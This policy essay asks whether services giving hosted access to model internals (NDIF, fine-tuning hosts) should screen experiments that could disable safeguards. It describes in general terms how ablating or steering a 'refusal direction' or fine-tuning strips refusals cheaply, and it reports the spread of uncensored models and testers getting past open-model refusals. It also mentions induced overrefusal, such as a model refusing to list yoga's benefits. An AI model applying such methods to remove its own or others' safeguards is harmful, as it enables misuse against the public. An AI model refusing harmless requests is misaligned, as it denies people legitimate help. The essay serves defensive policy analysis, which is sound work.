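# Should Providers of Access to Model Internals Screen Experiments That Could Disable Safeguards?

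## What access to model internals is, and how it can disable safeguards

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, turns input text into output text by doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers. Most users see only the text. Researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does work with the numbers in this arithmetic, which are called the model's internals. Some have their own copy of the model. Others go through a provider, an organisation that runs a model on its own machines and lets outsiders read, change or retrain its internals over the internet.

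Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Refusal is one kind of safeguard, a term used here for anything that stops a model from helping with harm. Researchers who study how refusal works inside models have found that they can switch much of it off, often with a small change. Their work helps people build sturdier refusals, but it also gives people a usable way to bypass existing ones. Because a single experiment may well do both, a provider cannot simply sort experiments into good and bad.

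### The numbers inside a model

Suppose a hotel has a tiny model that picks a cheerful or apologetic reply to each guest's email. The model multiplies the number of pleased words by 1 and the number of angry words by −2, then adds the results to get a mood score. It picks a cheerful reply if the score is above zero and an apologetic one otherwise. An email about a lovely room and an awful breakfast scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the guest gets an apology.

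The multipliers 1 and −2 are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one email to the next. The mood of −1 is an activation, an intermediate value that exists only while the model handles this email. A gradient measures how much a result changes relative to a small change in a number it depends on. Raising the second weight by 0.1, from −2 to −1.9, raises this guest's mood by 0.1, from −1 to −0.9, so the gradient is 1.

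An engineer with access to these numbers can change the model's behavior in several ways. One is steering, such as adding 3 to every mood before the model picks its reply. The guest with the awful breakfast then gets a cheerful answer, although the weights haven't changed. Another is ablation, which means removing one part of the computation to see what depends on it. If the engineer fixes the mood at zero, every guest gets an apology, even the delighted ones, which shows that the choice of reply depends on the mood. A third is fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. If the engineer supplied enough angry emails paired with cheerful replies, the training program would use the gradients to move the second weight from −2 to, say, −0.5, and the change would last until somebody trained the model again.

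At each stage of its computation, a real model holds a list of several thousand unlabelled numbers, called activations. Researchers look for a direction in that list, which is a combination of the numbers that rises and falls with something recognisable, such as whether the text is in French. They can then strengthen, weaken or remove the direction, much as the engineer did with the mood.

### From text-only access to downloaded weights

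Access comes in degrees, and each degree leaves something different in the provider's hands.

| Access | What the user can do | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send requests and read answers | The weights, any filters, a record of each request |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Submit training examples and use the retrained model | The original weights, any filters, a record of the training data |
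| Hosted reading of internals | Collect activations and gradients as the model runs | The weights, a record of each job |
| Full hosted access | Steer and ablate as well | The weights, a record of each job |
| Downloaded weights | All of this, on the user's own machines | Nothing |

Releasing a model's weights is the biggest step, because anyone can then download them and the developer cannot get them back. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI released. People used it to make child sexual abuse material, and the company had no practical way to undo the damage because copies had spread so widely. With hosted access, users never hold the weights, so a provider who learns of a problem can update the model, withdraw it or close an account.

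Bau, who runs a hosted service, presents this arrangement as a middle way between closed models, which outsiders cannot examine, and open ones, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Bau wrote the memo to promote a project, but the point about custody holds regardless. Bau also notes that researchers can do most of their work while downloading very little. A host can therefore cap outgoing data so low that stealing a copy of a very large model would take the service's entire bandwidth for months or years, and a watchful host would notice.

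### NDIF and its NNsight library

Bau's service is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). According to NDIF, a team at Northeastern University in Boston develops it with a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and the University of Illinois supplies the computing capacity. The main argument for the service is that large models are hard to run. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) reviewed 184 papers on the inner workings of models and found that about 61 per cent of those published since February 2023 still studied small, weak models, even though much better open-weight ones were available. They attribute this partly to engineering difficulties. Just loading a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of memory spread over many processors, which few university groups can manage.

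A researcher who uses NDIF writes an experiment in the programming language Python with NNsight, a free software library. NNsight turns the code into what its developers call an intervention graph, a record of which internal values to read, which to overwrite and what to calculate from them. The graph goes to NDIF, whose servers carry out its steps while running a model that is already loaded. NDIF returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. In the developers' demonstration, a researcher increases three activations inside a small model from Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, while it continues the phrase "The truth is the". The researcher gets back the model's scores for the next word, and "lie" has the highest score.

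Researchers using NDIF never handle the weights directly, and its servers accept only operations on a fixed list. A user can simulate an edited weight within one job without altering the model that others are using. NDIF also authorises and tracks each person's usage. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain these controls as ways to keep users from interfering with one another and to share the machines fairly. They are not a way to judge an experiment's purpose, since the list of permitted operations does not distinguish an ablation aimed at refusal from one aimed at grammar. The developers' ethics statement cautions that this kind of transparency may enable abuse, and it urges responsible use and monitoring.

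According to its *Get Started* page, NDIF hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 models. Its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, lists the largest Llama 3.1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell, with other models deployed on demand. All of these are open-weight models from 2025 or earlier. Neither page lists closed models such as Claude, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that the developers of closed models could offer the same kind of access without giving up the weights.

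Sources describe NDIF's registration rules differently. The sign-up page offers a free key and describes the models as open for public use. The FAQ in NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the NSF-funded machines to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator and who create an account through a login service for research institutions. lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, the guide to a third-party program that connects to NDIF, says access is restricted to users based in the United States. Granted AI's *NSF National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) for LLM Transparency Research*, an entry in a commercial grants directory, adds that users accept a service agreement and submit a brief statement of intended use, though neither requirement appears in NDIF's FAQ or on its sign-up page. By all these accounts, NDIF mainly checks who users are. The statement of intended use, if NDIF does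 ask for one, comes closest to a check on what they plan to do.

### How much of refusal hangs on one direction

Such checks seem worth discussing because of a finding from June 2024. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each model's activations they found one direction, called the refusal direction, that largely determines whether the model refuses. Before any change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced harmful answers. The models also refused harmless requests when the direction was added. For example, one of Google's Gemma models refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

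The altered models lost little else. On three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest altered model from each family scored within 1.5 percentage points of the original. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 points. Altering a model with 70 billion weights cost less than five dollars in computing.

The results were less uniform than the paper's title suggests. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the altered versions of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, complied with roughly 75 to 84 per cent, and adding the default instructions made almost no difference. The altered Llama 2 models complied with 61 to 80 per cent when the request stood alone, but with only 4 to 23 per cent when it followed the model's default instructions, a few lines of text that include safety guidelines. Arditi and colleagues could not fully explain the difference between the families. A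 host could insist on such instructions, although, as the paper notes, somebody with complete control of a model can leave them out.

The same study also gives a reason not to ban this kind of work. Adding certain strings of odd text to a harmful request can get a model to answer it, and using them requires no access to internals. The study found that one such string worked on a small Qwen model by suppressing the refusal direction. This result covers only one string and one model, but it gives defenders something to look for.

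Later papers found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports whole regions of directions, called cones, in every model tested. A cone can have up to five dimensions, and any direction inside it controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse in the same way whatever the reason. They compared 11 sets of requests, including ones that were harmful, too vague to answer, beyond what a language model can do, or harmless but easy to mistake for harmful. Each set had a clearly distinct direction. Typical pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

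But when Joad and colleagues strengthened any one of these directions, the effect was much the same, and the model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The way it refused varied, from citing a policy to asking for missing details. Removing directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. Removing a single composite direction covering all 11 sets suppressed refusal broadly.

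Providers still have reason for concern. Although refusal has more structure than the 2024 paper described, the part that guards against harm is the part that one simple change removes most cleanly. The more serious doubt is about which models the result covers. All three papers studied open-weight models released in 2024 or earlier, and Arditi and colleagues say the finding may not carry over to larger or proprietary ones. It is unknown whether refusal is equally fragile in the strongest closed models of 2026.

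Fine-tuning is an older way to disable a model's refusals. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmful examples undid refusal, and other work in which even harmless training data weakened it. A user can therefore weaken a model's safeguards by accident. People also share downloadable models with the refusals already removed, which affects whether a host's caution achieves anything.

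### What a host can keep running

Besides training a model to refuse, a host can place safeguards around it. A filter is a separate program that reads requests before the model receives them, or answers before the user does. Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. Arditi and colleagues scored their models' answers with Llama Guard 2, an open-weight model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content, and a host could put the same sort of program between its main model and its users. The filter has its own weights and runs where the user cannot reach it, so steering or ablating the main model would not change it. However, someone who has downloaded the main model can run it without the filter.

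Filters are harder to apply to research access than to chat. They mostly check text, but users of internals often ask for activations or other raw numbers, which a text filter cannot assess. Filters also conflict with the research itself, because finding out whether an ablation disabled refusal requires a person or program to examine the harmful answers that a filter exists to block. NDIF's design suggests a partial solution. Its servers can calculate a measurement and return only the result, so a host could in principle report how often an altered model complied without releasing any of its answers. This would work for a study that needs only the rate, but not for one in which researchers need to read the answers.

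Besides filters and monitoring, providers can use screening, tiered access, and post-hoc audits. Screening means judging an experiment before or while it runs. People can read a proposal, or software can check each job, as the company Goodfire has done by filtering the patterns that its users can steer. Under tiered access, a provider gives deeper access to users who have passed stricter checks. Vetting users for Tinker, a fine-tuning service, is a simple example. In a post-hoc audit, the provider records experiments and inspects some or all of them after they have run.

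### The comparison with the life sciences

Biologists have faced this kind of choice for much longer. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm. Almost any biology could indirectly help a poisoner, so the term covers only the small part that would help without much further work. For example, a study of how a virus spreads between mammals may guide vaccine makers but may also help an attacker work out what to aim for. The United States government has had a formal DURC policy since 2012. Biologists and officials have written tests for which experiments need review, set up committees to apply them and argued over what to publish. This work has left a record of what it caught, what it missed and the burdens it imposed, and AI has no record of similar length.

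The comparison is weak in several places, most obviously scale, and the weaknesses affect some controls more than others. A risky pathogen experiment needs a laboratory, trained staff and months of work, so a committee can read the plan for each one. The refusal experiment on a 70-billion-weight model cost under five dollars, and jobs on NDIF may run for a fraction of a second. One project can easily consist of thousands of jobs, most of them small variations of each other. People could still review each project at that scale, but software would have to review the individual jobs.

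Results are also easier to reuse than in virology, where someone who reads a paper about a modified virus still needs materials and laboratory skill. A refusal direction is a list of thousands of numbers, a smaller file than most photographs, and anyone with the same open-weight model can apply it immediately. Bau's cap on outgoing data would expose the theft of a whole model but would not detect a file this small. The danger is smaller with a closed model, because a direction mostly works only on the model it came from, and anyone who has it would still need a host willing to apply it.

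DURC review in the United States has relied heavily on conditions that the government attaches to its research funding, which universities accept to keep the money. NDIF, a university project with an NSF grant, fits that pattern, but many other hosts do not. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* cover online services that customers use to train, fine-tune and evaluate AI models for their own business purposes, including commercial ones. This work can happen without a research funder being involved or even knowing about it. The company writes its own rules, and it could lose customers if those rules are strict or slow to apply.

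A host can check an experiment more directly than a biologist's review committee can, because the host runs the experiment itself, while the committee approves a plan and doesn't observe the work that follows. NNsight's intervention graphs are complete descriptions of what the researcher asked the model to do, and a host can store and rerun them. A reviewer who had doubts a month later could therefore check the experiment itself instead of somebody's account of it.

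## Deciding whether screening would prevent any harm

Screening will delay or turn away some honest researchers, so a provider needs some idea of how much harm it would prevent. That depends mostly on what an attacker would do after being refused. Screening would delay an attacker by only a few minutes if they could download the same model with its refusals already removed, but it might stop one who wanted a closed model that only one company runs.

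### Research that has to weaken safeguards

If a model refuses every question about making a biological weapon, a tester learns almost nothing about how much it could help someone who later removed the refusals. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, gave this as one reason outside auditors need more than text-only access. They argued that fine-tuning lets auditors look for harmful abilities that safety training has hidden but not erased.

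Other researchers test safeguards by retraining, steering or ablating a model to see how much it takes to make its refusals fail. Those who want to know where refusal happens in a model have to switch refusal off, as Arditi and colleagues did.

| Research | Why it weakens safeguards | Least access that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | Refusals hide what the model can do | Text only, if the developer supplies a version without refusals; otherwise hosted fine-tuning |
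| Testing whether safeguards survive tampering | The test is an attempt to break them | Hosted fine-tuning for retraining; full hosted access for steering and ablation |
| Finding where a model computes refusal | Researchers must switch refusal off to confirm they have found it | Full hosted access |

Casper and colleagues also listed which audit techniques each degree of access permits. In their list, full hosted access permits every technique that works on the model itself, and only copying the weights requires possessing them. A host can therefore support all of this research without handing over the weights, but only if it allows some experiments that weaken safeguards.

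For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what kinds of model access researchers use. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, 14 used models built by the researchers' own organisations, 9 used open models and 2 combined several kinds of access. None relied solely on an API, an interface through which outside programs query a hosted model. The 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities and safety needed less access, and 5 of them used only an API. The interviewees expected such evaluations to need deeper access as models improved.

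Text-only access doesn't help much with studying tampering, because an attacker who holds a model's weights can do more than prompt it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats text-only access as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that it shows how a system would behave in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. That position is reasonable for audits of a finished chat product.

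Testing of this kind is still scarce. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) found that developers still mostly limited outside evaluators to text. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one leading open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately fine-tuning it for harm before release to test how dangerous an attacker could make it. A host that refused all such work would make this testing scarcer.

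### What a refused attacker would do instead

A provider has to weigh these gains against the marginal risk, meaning the harm that access adds beyond what an attacker could do without it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on whether developers should release weights, describes a procedure that works well for hosts too. A reviewer names the groups affected, lists each group's substitutes and estimates how much capability each group would gain over a fixed period. The reviewer also states what protection defenders could put in place in that time, and when.

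If NDIF refused to run an attacker's experiment on the 8-billion-weight Llama, the attacker could instead download one of many small open-weight models whose safeguards have already been removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted such models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people posted 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on ordinary computers. About 41 per cent of all the entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits a laptop or a gaming PC.

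An earlier count was similar. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, identified 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 models on the same site. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in total, though many of those will be repeat or automated downloads. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5 per cent of them. The two totals don't show a trend, since the studies searched in different ways, and 10a Labs had an AI model classify its finds without checking a sample by hand. The exact number hardly matters to a provider, because an attacker needs only one such model.

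Taking models down doesn't remove them for long either. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. One of them, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the count, but according to 10a Labs other people's copies of the models remain in circulation. The altered models aren't perfect substitutes, since an earlier survey that 10a Labs cites found that such models complied with about 74 per cent of unsafe requests. Even so, if one research host turned attackers away, probably few of them would be left with only an 8-billion-weight model that refuses unsafe requests.

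### Open-weight models too large for most people to run

Few people own a machine that can run the largest open-weight models. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) priced the equipment for the largest Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights and appears on NDIF's list. The processors alone cost at least $200,000 with the weights stored at reduced precision and $300,000 at the original precision. An attacker who wants to ablate refusal from this model but can't afford that equipment needs to use somebody else's, and a research host already has it running.

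A refused attacker could rent processors from another company. Solaiman and colleagues note that renting processors is often easier than buying them, and that free credits from cloud companies can end up with malicious users. The attacker could also go to another host that doesn't screen. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that commissioned an altered model with 24 billion weights and sells an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That model is far smaller than the largest Llama, but many attackers would settle for it.

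An attacker may not need an altered model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks in simulated settings. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two large Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals with little effort. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at breaking into a simulated corporate network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For hacking at least, a host that screens experiments to protect the refusals of models like these is protecting a weak safeguard.

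These models can do real damage, so the case isn't trivial. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2. Starting from security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, the model produced working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

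The number of refused attackers who would have no substitute is therefore more uncertain here than for a small model. Some want an altered version of a particular large model and can't afford to rent or don't know how. Most publicly available altered models are much smaller. But this group shrinks over time as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. The group also shrinks whenever a rival host offers the same model without screening, so a host's own rules matter less than those of the most permissive host its users could reach.

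### Closed frontier models

With a closed model, the attacker can't take the weights elsewhere. An attacker refused deeper access could still try to get round the safeguards through the ordinary chat service, where the developer's filters and monitoring apply. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that attacks developed on open models had also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. The attacker could instead use the best open-weight model, and how much they'd lose depends on how far it lags behind the closed one.

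AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own index of hacking ability.

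Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months across capabilities from January to May 2026. On its index the gap was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But public tests may overstate open models' abilities. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. According to the post, private tests may also overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosts that may run the open models badly. A lag of four months to a year seems a fair estimate.

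The gap can be much smaller in a particular field. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts OpenAI's August 2025 tests of gpt-oss against tampering. On questions about hands-on biology and laboratory troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in showing that the model added little. Still, the comparison is the right one, and on that test an attacker refused access to the closed model would have done almost as well with an open one.

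Tests published since June don't support some commentators' view that restricting closed models is already pointless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued this that month about Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest Chinese open-weight model yet. According to Aspen Digital, the technology policy arm of the Aspen Institute, AISI and its American counterpart found K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest closed models. AISI had also cautioned that the shorter lag it measured didn't predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

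The lag does show that this kind of protection is temporary. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. If defenders don't use those months, screening mostly postpones the harm.

### Safeguards built to survive tampering

The cases so far rest on the assumption that an attacker who removes a model's refusals still has a capable model. Some researchers are trying to make that untrue, and if they succeed, hosts will have less to screen for. The 2026 survey by Casper and colleagues describes the state of this work.

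One approach is to train a model so that later tampering fails. Developers may simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until the safeguards hold, remove parts of the model that store dangerous knowledge, or add noise to the activations that dangerous topics produce. Inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attacked the defences, the best held for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

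Filtering the training data looks more promising. The developer takes dangerous material out of the text before the model ever learns from it, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gets a model that complies but doesn't know the answer. O'Brien and others built a filter of this kind in 2025 for knowledge related to biological weapons. It used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, and the filtered models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The price was that the filter also threw out many harmless documents. (O'Brien is a co-author of the survey too, though the survey is frank about the method's limits.)

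Filtering has considerable limits. Another team found that a version of it did not help with gpt-oss. It seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics within them, and it doesn't make refusals more durable. It may not suit hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper with the question. An attacker may also be able to run thousands of steps of fine-tuning in minutes for tens of dollars. Finding the right material to train on may be harder, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

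Steering and ablation don't give a model knowledge it never had, so a host that offers a well-filtered model for those experiments, but not for fine-tuning, should keep most of the filter's benefit in biology. The host would have more reason to be careful with fine-tuning jobs on the same model.

### A worked estimate

A provider can put these considerations together in one multiplication:

**harm prevented = hostile users × share stopped × share with no substitute × harm each would do**

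Nobody has good figures for most of these terms. The figures below are assumptions chosen only to show how the terms interact. In this example, each host has 100 hostile users a year, and its screening stops half of them.

| | Small open-weight model | Large open-weight model | Closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile users a year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share stopped | 50% | 50% | 50% |
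| Share with no substitute | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| Harm each would do | $10,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| **Harm prevented a year** | **$5,000** | **$500,000** | **$5 million** |

For the small model, the benefit of screening depends mostly on the share of hostile users who have no substitute. Even perfect screening would prevent only $10,000 of harm, because 99 of the 100 hostile users it stopped would carry on with a downloaded model. That would pay a reviewer for only a short time, and review would also delay research. A host in this position gains very little by improving its screening.

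The share with no substitute also has the largest effect on the estimate for the large model, but here it is very uncertain. If renting a machine is easy and other hosts don't screen, the share might be 2 per cent, which would lower the harm prevented to $50,000. If altered versions of the model are hard to find and run, it might be 50 per cent, which would raise the harm prevented to $1.25 million. A host could narrow this range at little expense by checking every few months whether an outsider can get an altered version of the same model running elsewhere, and what it costs.

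With the closed model, raising either percentage to 100 would only double the harm prevented, but the harm each user would do has no such limit. Suppose that one of the 100 users could cause $1 billion of damage, perhaps by disrupting a power grid, and the rest are as before. The average harm rises from $200,000 to about $10.2 million, and the harm prevented rises from $5 million to about $255 million. Almost all of the value then comes from the chance of stopping one person. A provider of a closed model should therefore care more about catching the worst experiments than about catching many bad ones.

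The third term has to allow for substitutes that are only partial, as they usually are. If an attacker would do $200,000 of harm with a closed model and $150,000 with an open one, a refusal prevents $50,000 of harm, so this attacker counts as a quarter of a person with no substitute. That fraction can change, so the provider should recalculate once an open-weight model catches up with the closed one and the closed model's column starts to resemble the large open-weight model's.

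### Whether a little friction deters unskilled misusers

The result for the small model depends on assuming that only 1 per cent of hostile users would give up. Many people think that figure is far too low, because most would-be misusers are neither skilled nor determined and a small obstacle would stop them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar argument about takedowns. It says that when platforms such as Hugging Face remove a model, some people can't find a copy, which is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Solaiman and colleagues argue, conversely, that easy interfaces let in malicious people with little technical ability.

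The disagreement matters because the harm prevented would rise from $5,000 to $150,000 if 30 per cent of the small model's hostile users gave up after a refusal. No study seems to have followed refused users to see what they do next, but the figures from 10a Labs provide an indirect test.

Until November 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how models work inside. Then a free tool reduced the job to a single command. The difficulty had evidently deterred many people. People posted about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it, and the number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

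People also seem to use altered models more when doing so is easier. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that were built on altered models or recommended them, and classed a quarter as plainly malicious. About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before the one-command tool existed, while Ollama, a program that makes models easy to download and run, was maturing. Ollama was mentioned in 43 per cent of the applications' instruction pages, and downloading directly from Hugging Face in 14 per cent.

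This is decent but limited evidence that friction matters. Interest in AI applications of every kind was growing in 2025, and 10a Labs had no comparison group of ordinary applications. The count also omits models that Hugging Face had already removed, so it may understate activity in the early months. And the number of applications is weak evidence of how much harm anyone did with them.

The bigger problem is applying the finding to research hosts. An obstacle deters people when the alternatives are harder than the route it blocks. Disabling a small model's refusals through NDIF requires getting an account and writing an experiment in Python, while downloading a small model without refusals from Ollama takes one command. The casual misusers whom friction would deter have no reason to use NDIF, and anyone who can write the experiment can manage the download. The evidence on friction therefore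 supports takedowns at Hugging Face and Ollama, where these models are easy to get, more than it supports screening small models at a research host.

The case for screening is stronger for a host that makes internals easy to use. If a website let visitors weaken refusal in a large model by moving a slider, without code or their own hardware, it would be the easy route, and some of the people it turned away would probably not look for another. Such a host has better grounds for assuming 30 per cent than 1 per cent, and the cheaper its screening, the sooner that difference would cover the cost.

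## Defining which experiments need review

A provider that screens experiments needs a trigger, a written test for which ones go to reviewers. The trigger has to be broad enough to catch dangerous projects without overwhelming reviewers with harmless ones. The US government has tried several triggers for risky biology since 2012. The early ones listed particular viruses and toxins, and the later ones described the results officials feared, but both kinds had serious gaps.

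### Lists of agents, 2012 to 2014

In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of government advisers, examined two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. The papers reported versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the dispute over publishing them revealed that the United States had no general policy on such work.

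The first policy came in March 2012 and applied to federally funded research. It asked whether a project involved any of 15 listed agents, including H5N1, Ebola, smallpox and the anthrax bacterium. It then asked whether the project was "reasonably anticipated" to produce any of seven effects, which Godbold, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) set out in full in *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification using annotated sequences*. In plain words, they are:

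- more harm from the agent
- weaker immunity to it, or less effective vaccines
- resistance to treatment, or an ability to escape detection
- greater stability or easier spread
- a change in the species or tissues it infects
- a more susceptible host population
- the return of an extinct agent

If both answers were yes, officials still had to decide whether the work was dual use research of concern (DURC), meaning that others could directly misapply its results.

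Checking a project against the list of agents took almost no judgement, but the other two steps took a good deal. The policy would have caught the ferret experiments, but it missed work on unlisted agents, and no coronavirus was on the list. It would also have missed a well-known Australian experiment of 2001, in which a modified mousepox virus killed 60 per cent of vaccinated mice. A policy can work without such a list. According to Godbold and colleagues, Britain's three largest funders of life-science research apply the same seven effects to all the life sciences. Epstein criticises the American policy for holding work that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than work with much smaller risks.

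The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had funded the ferret experiments, added a stricter rule in February 2013 for research reasonably anticipated to make H5N1 spread between mammals through respiratory droplets. The rule was clear but covered very little. Within weeks China reported deaths from another bird flu, H7N9, and in August HHS had to extend the rule to that virus. In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for similar work on influenza, SARS and MERS, which covered more research but still relied on naming viruses.

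### Describing the pathogen that results

In 2016 the NSABB proposed extra review for any project that researchers could reasonably anticipate would produce a pathogen likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death, regardless of what they started with. Epstein calls this a significant advance because it based the rule on risk rather than a list for the first time. The White House recommended the test to all departments in January 2017, and HHS put it into force that December in what became known as the P3CO framework.

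The new wording also had flaws. The official name for the products, "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", wrongly suggested that the starting virus must already be capable of causing a pandemic. The 2017 version also exempted surveillance and vaccine work regardless of what it produced, although the NSABB had said only that such work would rarely qualify for review. Finally, review was required only if the pathogen was "highly virulent". The virus that causes COVID-19 was only modestly virulent, so a project that might produce something like it could have escaped review.

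Applying the 2017 test also took far more judgement than checking a list, because the test set no numerical thresholds for "likely" or "highly". Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could decide that the coronavirus research they funded in Wuhan fell outside the test, and Epstein thinks the wording entitled them to do so.

A policy issued in May 2024 merged the DURC and pandemic rules. It lowered the threshold to "moderate to severe" disease, removed the two exemptions and reordered the confusing name. Epstein found that the test still did not cover a harmless microbe made dangerous or a pathogen designed from scratch, two gaps that changing a few words would have closed.

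The people who had to apply the policy had more basic worries. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on an October 2024 workshop where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed it. One participant pointed out that researchers alter the host range of ordinary laboratory organisms "all the time", so a literal reading would require a review for every *E. coli* project on campus. Another asked how anyone was supposed to define "directly" or "reasonably". A third described a stalemate over lists, because people needed a list of agents for guidance but would then treat anything not on it as automatically acceptable.

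Nobody found out how the policy would have worked. President Trump revoked it in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect.

### The 2026 definition

Its replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dates from July 20, 2026. It restores the seven effects from 2012 almost word for word but drops the 15 agents. It covers any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can harm people, animals or plants. To avoid covering most of microbiology, it adds the condition that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

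The policy divides projects by how likely the effect is. Research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, and the government will not fund it. Research that "could potentially" do so may receive funding after an independent body reviews it. Disputes about wording, which under the earlier policies concerned whether a project needed review, can now determine whether the government may fund it.

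The definitions don't help much with that decision. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk". It defines "has the potential" as referring to an outcome that relevant experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", but the category for potential cases uses a slightly different phrase. Someone sorting projects has to decide where a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk, without a number for either. The definition of "significant negative societal consequences" mostly restates the phrase, but its examples are useful: a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses in an important farm commodity.

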